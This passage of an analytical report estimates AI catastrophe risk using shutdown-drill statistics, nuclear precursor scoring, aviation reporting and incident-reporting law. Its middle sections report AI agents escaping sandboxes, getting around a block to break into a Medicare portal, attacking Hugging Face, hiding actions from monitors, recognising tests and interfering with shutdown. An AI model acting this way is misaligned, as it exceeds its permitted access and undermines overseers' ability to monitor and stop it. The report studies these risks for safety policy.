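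average failure on demand ≈ λτ/2

Lundteigen and Rausand's university lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also define this average as the share of a test interval during which the safeguard is not working. The 2 is there because a failure that arises at a random moment between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average.

With 0.1 hidden failures a year, the safeguard's average chance of failing when needed is 5 percent with yearly tests and 0.4 percent with monthly tests. The formula is accurate only when the result is small. If nobody tests the safeguard for ten years, the formula gives 50 percent, while an exact calculation gives 37 percent. The exact figure is almost the same as the 37.5 percent assumed in the two-safeguard model for shutdown before any rehearsals.

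Real tests rarely exercise everything that can fail. Suppose drills can reveal only 80 percent of hidden failures, and the other 20 percent go untested for ten years. The average failure on demand is then

(0.08 × τ/2) + (0.02 × 10/2)

The part after the plus sign is 10 percent, and more frequent drills do nothing to reduce it.

| Time between drills | Drills reveal every failure | Drills reveal 80 percent of failures |
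|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 percent | 14 percent |
| One month | 0.4 percent | 10.3 percent |
| One week | 0.1 percent | 10.1 percent |

Replacing yearly drills with weekly ones would lower the figure from 14 to about 10 percent. Keeping the yearly drills and adding one complete test after five years would lower it to 9 percent. In the two-safeguard model, yearly drills with 80 percent coverage would reduce the yearly risk from 0.02 to about 0.0125 percent. Without better coverage, more drills could not reduce it below about 0.011 percent.

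Some faults are present from installation and go undetected however often the same test is repeated. A fire detector in the wrong part of a room will pass whenever a technician holds smoke under it, but may not respond to a real fire. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, describe two ways to allow for such faults: a lower test coverage, or a fixed probability of failure that does not depend on the tests. Lundteigen (2007) notes that a functional test differs from a real demand for many "good" reasons, and that the failures it misses are often systematic.

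### What successful drills prove

A shutdown procedure that failed 5 percent of the time would have a 4.8 percent chance of succeeding in 59 drills in a row. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, 59 straight successes therefore support a failure rate below 5 percent. If one drill fails, it takes 93 drills to support the same conclusion.

Monthly drills would take almost five years to produce 59 successes. Showing by the same method that failure on demand is below 0.4 percent would take about 60 years of monthly drills. An operator who claims a figure that low relies on an assumed rate of hidden failures that the drill record can't confirm. AI developers also replace their systems every few months, so many of the 59 drills would have tested models and software that they no longer use.

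The calculation applies to real emergencies only if the drills resemble them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that they don't, and that in that case shutdown would fail half the time. Even if the drills had established a failure rate of 5 percent, the overall chance of failure in a real emergency would be 14 percent (0.8 × 5 percent + 0.2 × 50 percent).

### Rehearsals in other industries

Nuclear operators test their shutdown systems in parts. They measure how quickly the control rods enter the core, and they test the electrical circuits that release the rods. After the Salem failures, the American regulator told operators to test separately the two devices that can open each breaker, because a test of both together can succeed when only one works. This improved the coverage of the tests, which running the old tests more often would not have done.

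American nuclear plants also have to hold an emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years. The exercise can show whether officials would order an evacuation in time, but because residents don't have to take part, it provides much less evidence about whether the roads could handle the traffic.

Internet companies go further and rehearse on live systems. Netflix wrote a program that switches off its own servers at random during working hours, and Facebook has disconnected whole data centres to check that the others can take over. But on 4 October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut all of Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours, and the failure also disabled tools that engineers needed to fix it. The company said afterwards that it had never rehearsed losing its entire backbone network.

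Rehearsals can cause accidents. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began during a test of the reactor's emergency power supply. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly increased the power. Engineers at another Soviet plant had noticed this in tests three years earlier, but nobody corrected it in time. A drill on an AI system, like a false alarm, would usually do little harm, so there is less reason to avoid it.

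### Why drills on AI may be misleading

An operator can switch off only the computers it controls. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run a copy elsewhere, and a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them. A drill in the developer's own data centre would not test for such copies, even if it succeeded every time. If one in ten dangerous incidents involved a copy the operator couldn't reach, shutdown would fail at least 10 percent of the times it was needed.

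A short drill at a quiet hour also leaves out the people who depend on the service. Switching off a model for five minutes is very different from leaving hospitals, banks and government offices without it for a week. GovEvents' *Operational Resilience Series* advertised an online exercise in June 2026 in which organisations would practise coping with interruptions to AI services and test the minimum level of service they need. Such preparation could make managers more willing to use the shutdown command, though it does not improve the command itself.

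That willingness is hard to rehearse. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. In a scheduled drill, the order to stop comes at an agreed time and the company loses little by obeying it. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, staff received an alert and decided not to stop. A more realistic drill would begin with an ambiguous alarm and let staff decide whether to act on it.

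The AI system may also behave differently in a drill. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model, could tell about half the time that it was in a test. If a system recognised half of all shutdown drills and always complied in those, 59 successful drills would show only that its failure rate in real shutdowns is below about 10 percent, twice the usual bound. In experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but researchers disagree about whether the models tend to resist shutdown or were confused by conflicting instructions.

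### Exercises and a proposed law

Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on preventing a loss of control over AI but very little on what to do once it has happened, and proposes a framework for managing such incidents. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also see a need for emergency protocols.

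Most exercises that governments and institutes have described publicly are discussions. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants played American government departments deciding how to respond to ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, while signs of foreign interference emerged. The exercise rehearsed making that decision, which a purely technical drill leaves out, but participants did not have to switch anything off.

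Other exercises dealt with different problems. The two in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* covered how companies and governments should work together after an AI security incident. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 cybersecurity executives, including one from OpenAI, to the Pentagon. According to *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the purpose was to adopt AI agents for defence faster. No AI company appears to have published results from a series of live shutdown drills, so there is no public record from which to estimate how often a shutdown would fail when needed.

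Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee on 26 November. It covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

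Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government would be very unlikely to manage to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the legal standard and doing no more. That risk is greatest if companies only have to own a switch. Regular drills with published results would make a false sense of safety harder to sustain, though companies might still choose easy drills. The department's rules, due 90 days after enactment, would probably determine whether any drills are required.

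### Two unplanned trials at OpenAI

OpenAI has twice paused important work on its most capable models in 2026. These pauses provide some evidence about whether a developer will stop and how quickly, though OpenAI did not plan them as drills.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards successful attempts. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Rodriguez attributes the delay to the discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and says the company used the time to improve security and run more safety tests. The announcement came 11 days after OpenAI said it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and 29 days after it found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The pause applied to training,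 so customers could keep using the models already on sale.

The September pause was broader and apparently much faster. After a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them internally. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but earlier reports gave 20 September. The later date fits better with The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, because an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October would have begun on 20 September. The pause therefore began on the day of the incident if the later date is right, or 18 days after it if NDTV is right.

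OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed training and internal use, but did not announce this until 23 October. The training of its most advanced models resumed without internet access. Customers do not seem to have lost access to OpenAI's models. Some AI agents also kept working during the pause, because OpenAI had teams of them try to break out of its research environments before it restarted training.

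According to The Tribune, these agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version at the time.

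OpenAI said the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Earlier in the year, outside testers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported a more worrying flaw, which agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the repairs.

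OpenAI kept control of its computers during both pauses and chose what to stop, so neither pause tested whether it could stop a system that was resisting or had copied itself elsewhere. The pauses are better evidence of whether the company would order a shutdown, but two cases are too few to support a precise number. If every failure rate is treated as equally likely at the start and both pauses count as successes, the chance of failure next time is 25 percent, which would lower the yearly risk in the two-safeguard model from 0.02 to 0.016 percent. If the alert that staff dismissed before the Hugging Face break-in counts as a failure, the chance rises to 40 percent and the yearly risk to about 0.021 percent.

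### Christiano's argument and a reply

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in November 2026 on the risk of AI takeover. One theme was that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

He gave some of his reasons in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Christiano expects that slowing down would mean giving up a great deal once AI is rapidly improving AI. He doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice problems in time, and he thinks their security is too weak. If a company built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety reasons, there is a good chance that it or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. The company would then be racing against a thief who might take fewer precautions, and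 stopping its own copy would no longer end the danger. Christiano therefore wants developers to pause progress on algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets.

He also argues that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could be very hard to reverse if it involved a far more capable system. As the blogger thezvi (2026) summarizes the argument in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a company might be unable to afford to undo such a takeover of its computers, or might not survive the attempt. thezvi finds this plausible but suspects that many people do not believe a local takeover would grow into a global one. He lists several better outcomes: the system might obtain its reward and stop there, it might decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice in time to repair the damage.

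Christiano estimates that the risk of a takeover within the next year is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. If such a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe, 10 percent is 500 times the 0.02 percent estimate. He acknowledges that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases supports any such number, so his argument about shutdown deserves more weight than his percentage.

In a debate with Shapira, *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Prakash Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", although he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year. Narayanan, a former investment banker who co-hosts a programme about AI, argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that a market with many participants will prevent any single AI from taking control of the future. If he is right, owners could stop a dangerous system by refusing to pay for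 its computers, whether or not it obeyed a shutdown command.

The need for money and electricity limits AI systems, but it does not justify a probability of zero. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used computers that other people were already paying for. A business that depended on an AI system might also keep paying for it after the first signs of danger. A developer could test part of Narayanan's argument by having some of its staff take control of a computer cluster and timing how long everyone else took to cut the power.

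## What incident reporting would change

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and because the reactor was running at low power, its core was not damaged. Eighteen months later the same fault and the same mistake melted part of the core at Three Mile Island, where the operators had never heard about the Davis-Besse incident.

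With a working reporting system, other plants could have trained their operators on the Davis-Besse event, which would have made a meltdown less likely. Analysts could also have used the event to revise their estimate of that risk, probably upward.

In the two-safeguard model of AI risk, halving the number of dangerous incidents halves the yearly risk from 0.02 to 0.01 percent. Developers can achieve that by learning from past incidents only if most new incidents repeat old ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of dangerous incidents have a cause that somebody has already reported. Developers would have to prevent five out of six of those repeats to halve the total. Preventing only half of the repeats would lower the yearly risk to 0.014 percent.

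### How the nuclear regulator scores near misses

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which scores events at reactors by how close they came to damaging the core. The review led by Harold Lewis had recommended such analyses in 1978. The commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the scoring works.

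Nuclear plants have to report certain failures and shutdowns. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory check each report for warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or a failed safety system, and discard about 85 percent. An analyst reviews the rest and can drop some of them after a simple worst-case calculation.

For each event that remains, the analyst adjusts a risk model of that plant to match what happened. The analyst treats equipment that failed as failed, but allows for the chance that the crew could have restored it in time. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains that other failures that might have turned the event into an accident are assigned their ordinary probabilities of random failure. The model then gives the chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

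Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators doesn't work. If the other has a 2 percent chance of failing, and the crew would then have a 10 percent chance of not restoring power in time, the event scores 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. These inputs are invented, but the programme gave the same score to a similar event at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in 1996.

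If a fault lay hidden without causing a shutdown, the analyst calculates how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Events that score at least 1 in a million generally count as precursors, and those that score at least 1 in 1,000 count as significant. A second analyst and a manager check the work, and the plant gets 30 days to comment on any precursor. The regulator then publishes the analysis and looks for trends over the years.

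Davis-Besse had two more significant precursors after Three Mile Island. In 1985 it lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, and an operator mistakenly cut off the emergency supply. That event scored 1 in 100. In 2002 the plant scored 6 in 1,000 for several faults, including damage to the lid of the reactor vessel.

Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, and analysts examined 24 of them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The analysts counted ten accident precursors that year, including one that the plant had not reported. The total from 2015 to 2024 was 74, with no clear overall trend, which the regulator takes as a sign that safety measures are working. But inadequate procedures and failure to correct known problems were common causes, so a report does not prevent a repeat unless the plant acts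 on it.

The number of precursors is a poor guide to the danger. Two of the 74 precursors account for about 65 percent of the total risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that only 262 of 63,005 events from 1969 to 2005 scored above 1 in a million. Three of those 262, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, scored above 1 in 10, and they add more to the total risk than the 236 that scored below 1 in 1,000 combined.

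### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The United States started a national reporting system for aviation safety in 1976. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* describes it as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, with more than 2 million reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. The aviation regulator, the FAA, funds the system and offers limited immunity to people who report. NASA runs it, so a pilot can describe a mistake without sending the report to the body that could suspend their licence.

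Near misses have advantages over crashes as a source of evidence. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that they are much more common, that the crew survives to describe them, and that most don't expose anyone to legal claims.

It is much harder to establish how many accidents the reports have prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. NASA's *40 Years of Safer Aviation Through Reporting* describes the reports as one of 185 sources of information that the regulator and the industry use to manage risk, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the others.

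*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 voluntary reports by European airline pilots, found that confidential reporting helped airlines learn from incidents, but that opportunities to learn were often missing, especially when a pilot's poor decision had caused the incident. The study doesn't estimate how much reporting reduces accidents, and it doesn't support assuming that AI developers could halve their dangerous incidents.

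### Updating the yearly risk

Reports can also change the estimate. Suppose someone expects one serious AI near miss a year and thinks each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, which gives a yearly risk of 0.02 percent. If six near misses are reported the next year, that person would have reason to revise the estimate.

Six could be bad luck, or the true rate could be well above one a year. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, called shape and rate. The shape acts like a number of events already seen, and the rate acts like the number of years it took to see them. A prior with shape 1 and rate 1 therefore carries as much weight as one near miss in one year of experience. To update it, we add the new events to the shape and the new years to the rate:

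expected near misses a year = (1 + 6) / (1 + 1) = 3.5

yearly risk = 3.5 × 1/5,000 = 0.07 percent

The new estimate is three and a half times the old one. It is still uncertain, with a 90 percent range of about 1.6 to 5.9 near misses a year, or a risk of 0.03 to 0.12 percent a year.

The size of the change depends on how much experience the prior represents. The table compares the prior above with one equivalent to ten near misses in ten years.

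| Experience behind the prior | Yearly risk before | After a year with no near misses | After a year with six |
|---|---|---|---|
| One near miss in one year | 0.02 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.07 percent |
| Ten near misses in ten years | 0.02 percent | 0.018 percent | 0.029 percent |

For AI the weaker prior seems more appropriate, because developers replace their systems so often.

The calculation also treats the six near misses as independent. If they all came from one badly configured test, they would be closer to a single event, and counting them as one would leave the estimate at 0.02 percent. The Hugging Face break-in involved about 700 agents, but counting it as 700 near misses would do little to improve an estimate of the yearly rate.

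### When reports rise and danger does not

Many near misses go unreported, so an analyst sees only some of them. Suppose there are five a year and developers report 20 percent of them, or one a year. A new law then raises the share to 80 percent, so the analyst sees four. Anyone who treated the reports as a full count would conclude that the yearly risk had quadrupled, though it hadn't changed.

| Near misses a year | Share reported | Reports | Yearly risk from reports alone | Yearly risk from all near misses |
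|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 percent | 1 | 0.02 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 5 | 80 percent | 4 | 0.08 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 2.5 | 80 percent | 2 | 0.04 percent | 0.05 percent |

If 1 in 5,000 applies to every near miss, reported or not, the original estimate of 0.02 percent was five times too low. In the bottom row, the law has also helped developers halve the danger, but the number of reports has still doubled.

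Aviation reports have risen in a similar way. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, the American system reached 500,000 reports around its 25th anniversary in 2001. It has now received more than 2 million, so reports have come in at least three times as fast since 2001 as they did before. This does not mean that flying has become three times as dangerous.

There is one rough indication of how many AI incidents are not reported publicly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his allegation that the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and the 80 were not all successful attacks. If it is right, the public had heard of about a third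 of the incidents, and publishing the rest would roughly triple the count without any new incident.

OpenAI is also searching much harder for past incidents than before. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company spends more than $500,000 a day on having AI models search about 50 petabytes of data. Many of the incidents discovered in late 2026 will therefore have happened earlier, and some would have gone undiscovered without this search.

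Analysts can correct for part of this by sorting incidents by when they happened and recording how much activity the developer searched. They can also compare two independent sources. If victims discover ten incidents and the developer had already reported four of them, the developer reports about 40 percent of incidents, so 20 reports would suggest about 50 incidents in all. This method probably overestimates the percentage, because an incident that a victim notices is likely to be one the developer can notice too.

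### The number that reports cannot supply

The estimate of 0.07 percent assumes that each near miss has a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, and no data support that number. At 3.5 near misses a year, a chance of 1 in 500 would give a yearly risk of 0.7 percent, and a chance of 1 in 50,000 would give 0.007 percent. A tenfold disagreement about this chance changes the estimate more than the increase from one near miss to six does.

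A record of near misses without a catastrophe sets only a weak upper limit on the chance that a near miss leads to one. By the 5 percent standard behind the rule of three, six harmless near misses are compatible with a chance as high as 39 percent each. Even 80 would show only that the chance is below about 4 percent. Supporting a limit of 1 in 5,000 would take about 15,000 harmless near misses, and they would all have to be equally dangerous.

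Nuclear analysts can make better estimates because they know which parts of a reactor stand between a fault and a damaged core, and roughly how often each part fails. They can also check their totals against past core melts. Nobody has a comparable model of the steps from an escaped AI agent to the end of human control. The nuclear programme also assesses risk only up to core damage, which is far short of a catastrophe for humanity. The meltdown at Three Mile Island, for example, caused no immediate deaths.

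An AI programme could also study a less extreme outcome. For example, analysts could use network records, passwords the agents had obtained and the time staff took to respond to estimate the chance that an incident would have ended with agents running on computers that nobody could switch off. Their analysis would show which safeguards came closest to failing.

Trends in near misses are also hard to interpret if the chance that such an incident becomes a catastrophe is changing. If better security halved the number of incidents while more capable agents made each one three times as likely to become a catastrophe, the yearly risk would rise by 50 percent.

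### Warning shots or security failures

People who disagree about the chance per near miss often disagree about what happened in 2026. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the legislators who wrote the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot". OpenAI used the same phrase. On this view, the break-in matters because the agents pursued a narrow goal in ways nobody had told them to, and more capable agents that did the same might be impossible to stop.

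In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and calls the attack the "predictable result" of a company culture that puts growth before safety. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) also considers it a foreseeable failure of governance, because OpenAI chose the test, its goals and which safeguards to leave off. If Bonta and Branch are right, better isolation and stricter management should prevent most repeats.

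In its reply to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. Agents from its competitor Anthropic have also escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. This is evidence against blaming one company's culture, though carelessness across the industry could still be the cause.

Another incident that fits both views occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese stresses that the agent had been blocked from the portal and found a way around the block. His deputy, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor". The portal was an old system separate from patients' records, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached them.

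The choice between these views greatly affects the estimate. Suppose a near miss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an existential catastrophe if it is an early form of losing control, and a 1 in 100,000 chance if it is an ordinary security failure. At 3.5 near misses a year, the yearly risk is 0.35 percent in the first case and 0.0035 percent in the second. Someone who gave the more alarming view only a one in ten chance of being right would still estimate the yearly risk at 0.038 percent, nearly twice 0.02 percent.

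The two explanations can both be partly right, since careless management is one way a company could lose control of an AI system. Bonta expects such incidents to become larger and more frequent without better safeguards. The next few years should provide some evidence, because ordinary security failures should become rarer as developers repair their systems. It will be harder to blame careless management if agents keep finding new routes after each repair.

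An early case is the escape of 20 September 2026, which happened after OpenAI had strengthened its security and led to the company's second pause. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. The escape fits the more alarming view, but the delay looks like an ordinary failure that an automatic stop could prevent.

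### Eighty-three days to report the Medicare breach

The Australian case also shows how slowly a report can travel. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
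| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national AI and cybersecurity bodies |

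OpenAI had sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He said the lesson is "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

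The report took 83 days to reach the agency, and OpenAI knew of the breach for at least 29 of them. A rule requiring a report within 15 days of discovery would have brought it forward by at least two weeks, and a 72-hour rule by at least 26 days. Both deadlines start at discovery, so they have little effect if the developer doesn't look for incidents, and neither would have shortened the period before OpenAI documented the breach, which could have been as long as 54 days.

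Because of the delay, OpenAI also missed a chance to learn from the Medicare breach, which happened about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the breach in June, staff would have known that one of their agents had already broken into an outside system. They might still have continued, since they had dismissed another alert that month, but they would have had a much stronger reason to stop.

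### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main reporting laws cover serious harm much better than near misses.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom and how fast | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Mostly not, though a serious breach can count without injuries |
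| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Only some cases of deception |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar incidents to California's | State regulators, within 72 hours | Few |

The European law requires a report "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. The code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

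Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, lists three kinds of incident under California's law that require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes harm, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The statute also includes a fourth kind, which requires no injury, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

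*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. But the state found that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A regulator who relied only on mandatory reports would have had no record of one of the year's most informative incidents.

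Data protection law did apply to the break-in, but Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that in Britain and the EU the duty to report a breach of personal data falls, as usual, on the victim. A victim that hasn't noticed the breach, as in the Medicare case, can't report it. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome it.

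In September 2026 the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents. An arrangement between governments puts no direct duty on companies, so each government can pass on only what it has learned from its developers or its own investigations.

Confidentiality limits what outsiders can do with the reports. The public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and companies can remove trade secrets before legislators see the reports (CalMatters 2025). The state will start publishing summaries in 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, as it does for pilots, but outside researchers will need enough detail to separate serious incidents from minor ones. The nuclear regulator publishes its analysis of each precursor, so other experts can check the score it assigns.

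California may soon widen its definition of a reportable incident. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations he released on 18 November include broader incident reporting. If they become law, the number of reports will probably jump in the first year, even if AI systems become safer. Analysts could avoid mistaking that jump for a rise in danger by asking developers to apply the new definition to their 2026 incidents as well.

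## Which decisions the figure can support

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before there are enough incident reports to show how dangerous it is. A rough estimate can support a decision if the decision would be the same at every plausible value of the risk. For an estimate of 0.02 percent a year, a reasonable range is 0.0002 to 2 percent, a factor of a hundred in either direction. If a measure is worth taking across that whole range, the exact risk doesn't matter. The estimate is too rough to show whether a measure is worthwhile if it is only worth taking when the risk is above 0.1 percent.

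The range covers most estimates for AI, from the sceptics' 0.0015 percent a year to Evan Hubinger's forecast of at least 1.05 percent, but leaves out the extremes. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50 percent, which is about 7 percent a year. Prakash Narayanan, the former investment banker, puts it at zero. Anyone who takes either view seriously needs a wider range, and fewer decisions will pass the test with it.

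### How much risk is tolerable

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, thinks humanity would accept an extinction risk from AI of about 1 in 100 million a year. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes the figure from testimony he gave in December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. A risk of 0.02 percent a year is 20,000 times Russell's limit. The risk would be intolerable by his standard even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, because it would still be 200 times the limit.

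In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell defends the limit by reasoning that if people accept a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. But reactors have never been that safe, since the worldwide record is about one core-melt accident per 5,000 reactor-years. In his testimony, he also compared the limit with the background risk from asteroids. Ord's estimate for large asteroids over the next hundred years works out to 1 in 12 million a year, so if one in eight such impacts caused extinction, the risk would be close to Russell's limit. People already live with that asteroid risk, but the comparison doesn't establish how much more risk they would accept.

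Regulators allow higher risks of smaller disasters. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an American aviation standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have at most a 1 in a billion chance per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator calls a risk of death "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The table divides three possible extinction risks by each limit, assuming continuous flight to convert the aviation limit to an annual one.

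| Limit | Risk of 0.0002 percent a year | Risk of 0.02 percent | Risk of 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1 in 100 million a year | 200 times the limit | 20,000 times | 2 million times |
| Nuclear, "broadly acceptable" | 2 times | 200 times | 20,000 times |
| Aviation | 0.2 times | 23 times | 2,300 times |
| Nuclear, "unacceptable" | 0.02 times | 2 times | 200 times |

A risk of 0.02 percent exceeds all four limits, but the bottom of the range would meet the two looser ones. Whether the risk is acceptable therefore depends on how strict the limit should be.

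In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer says the highest yearly risk that well-run American oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. That is about the average American's yearly chance of dying in a car crash. The 0.02 percent figure is twice this limit, but the limit applies to accidents that kill one person. Where an accident could kill hundreds or thousands, the engineer explains, companies add several layers of protection and do not start an operation unless they can guarantee its safety to the required standard.

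Risk limits for individual deaths do not carry over to extinction, partly because the deaths would not be independent, since either everybody dies or nobody does. Growiec and Prettner point out that births can make up for individual deaths, and they cite evolutionary research suggesting that it is adaptive to fear shared risks more than risks people face separately.

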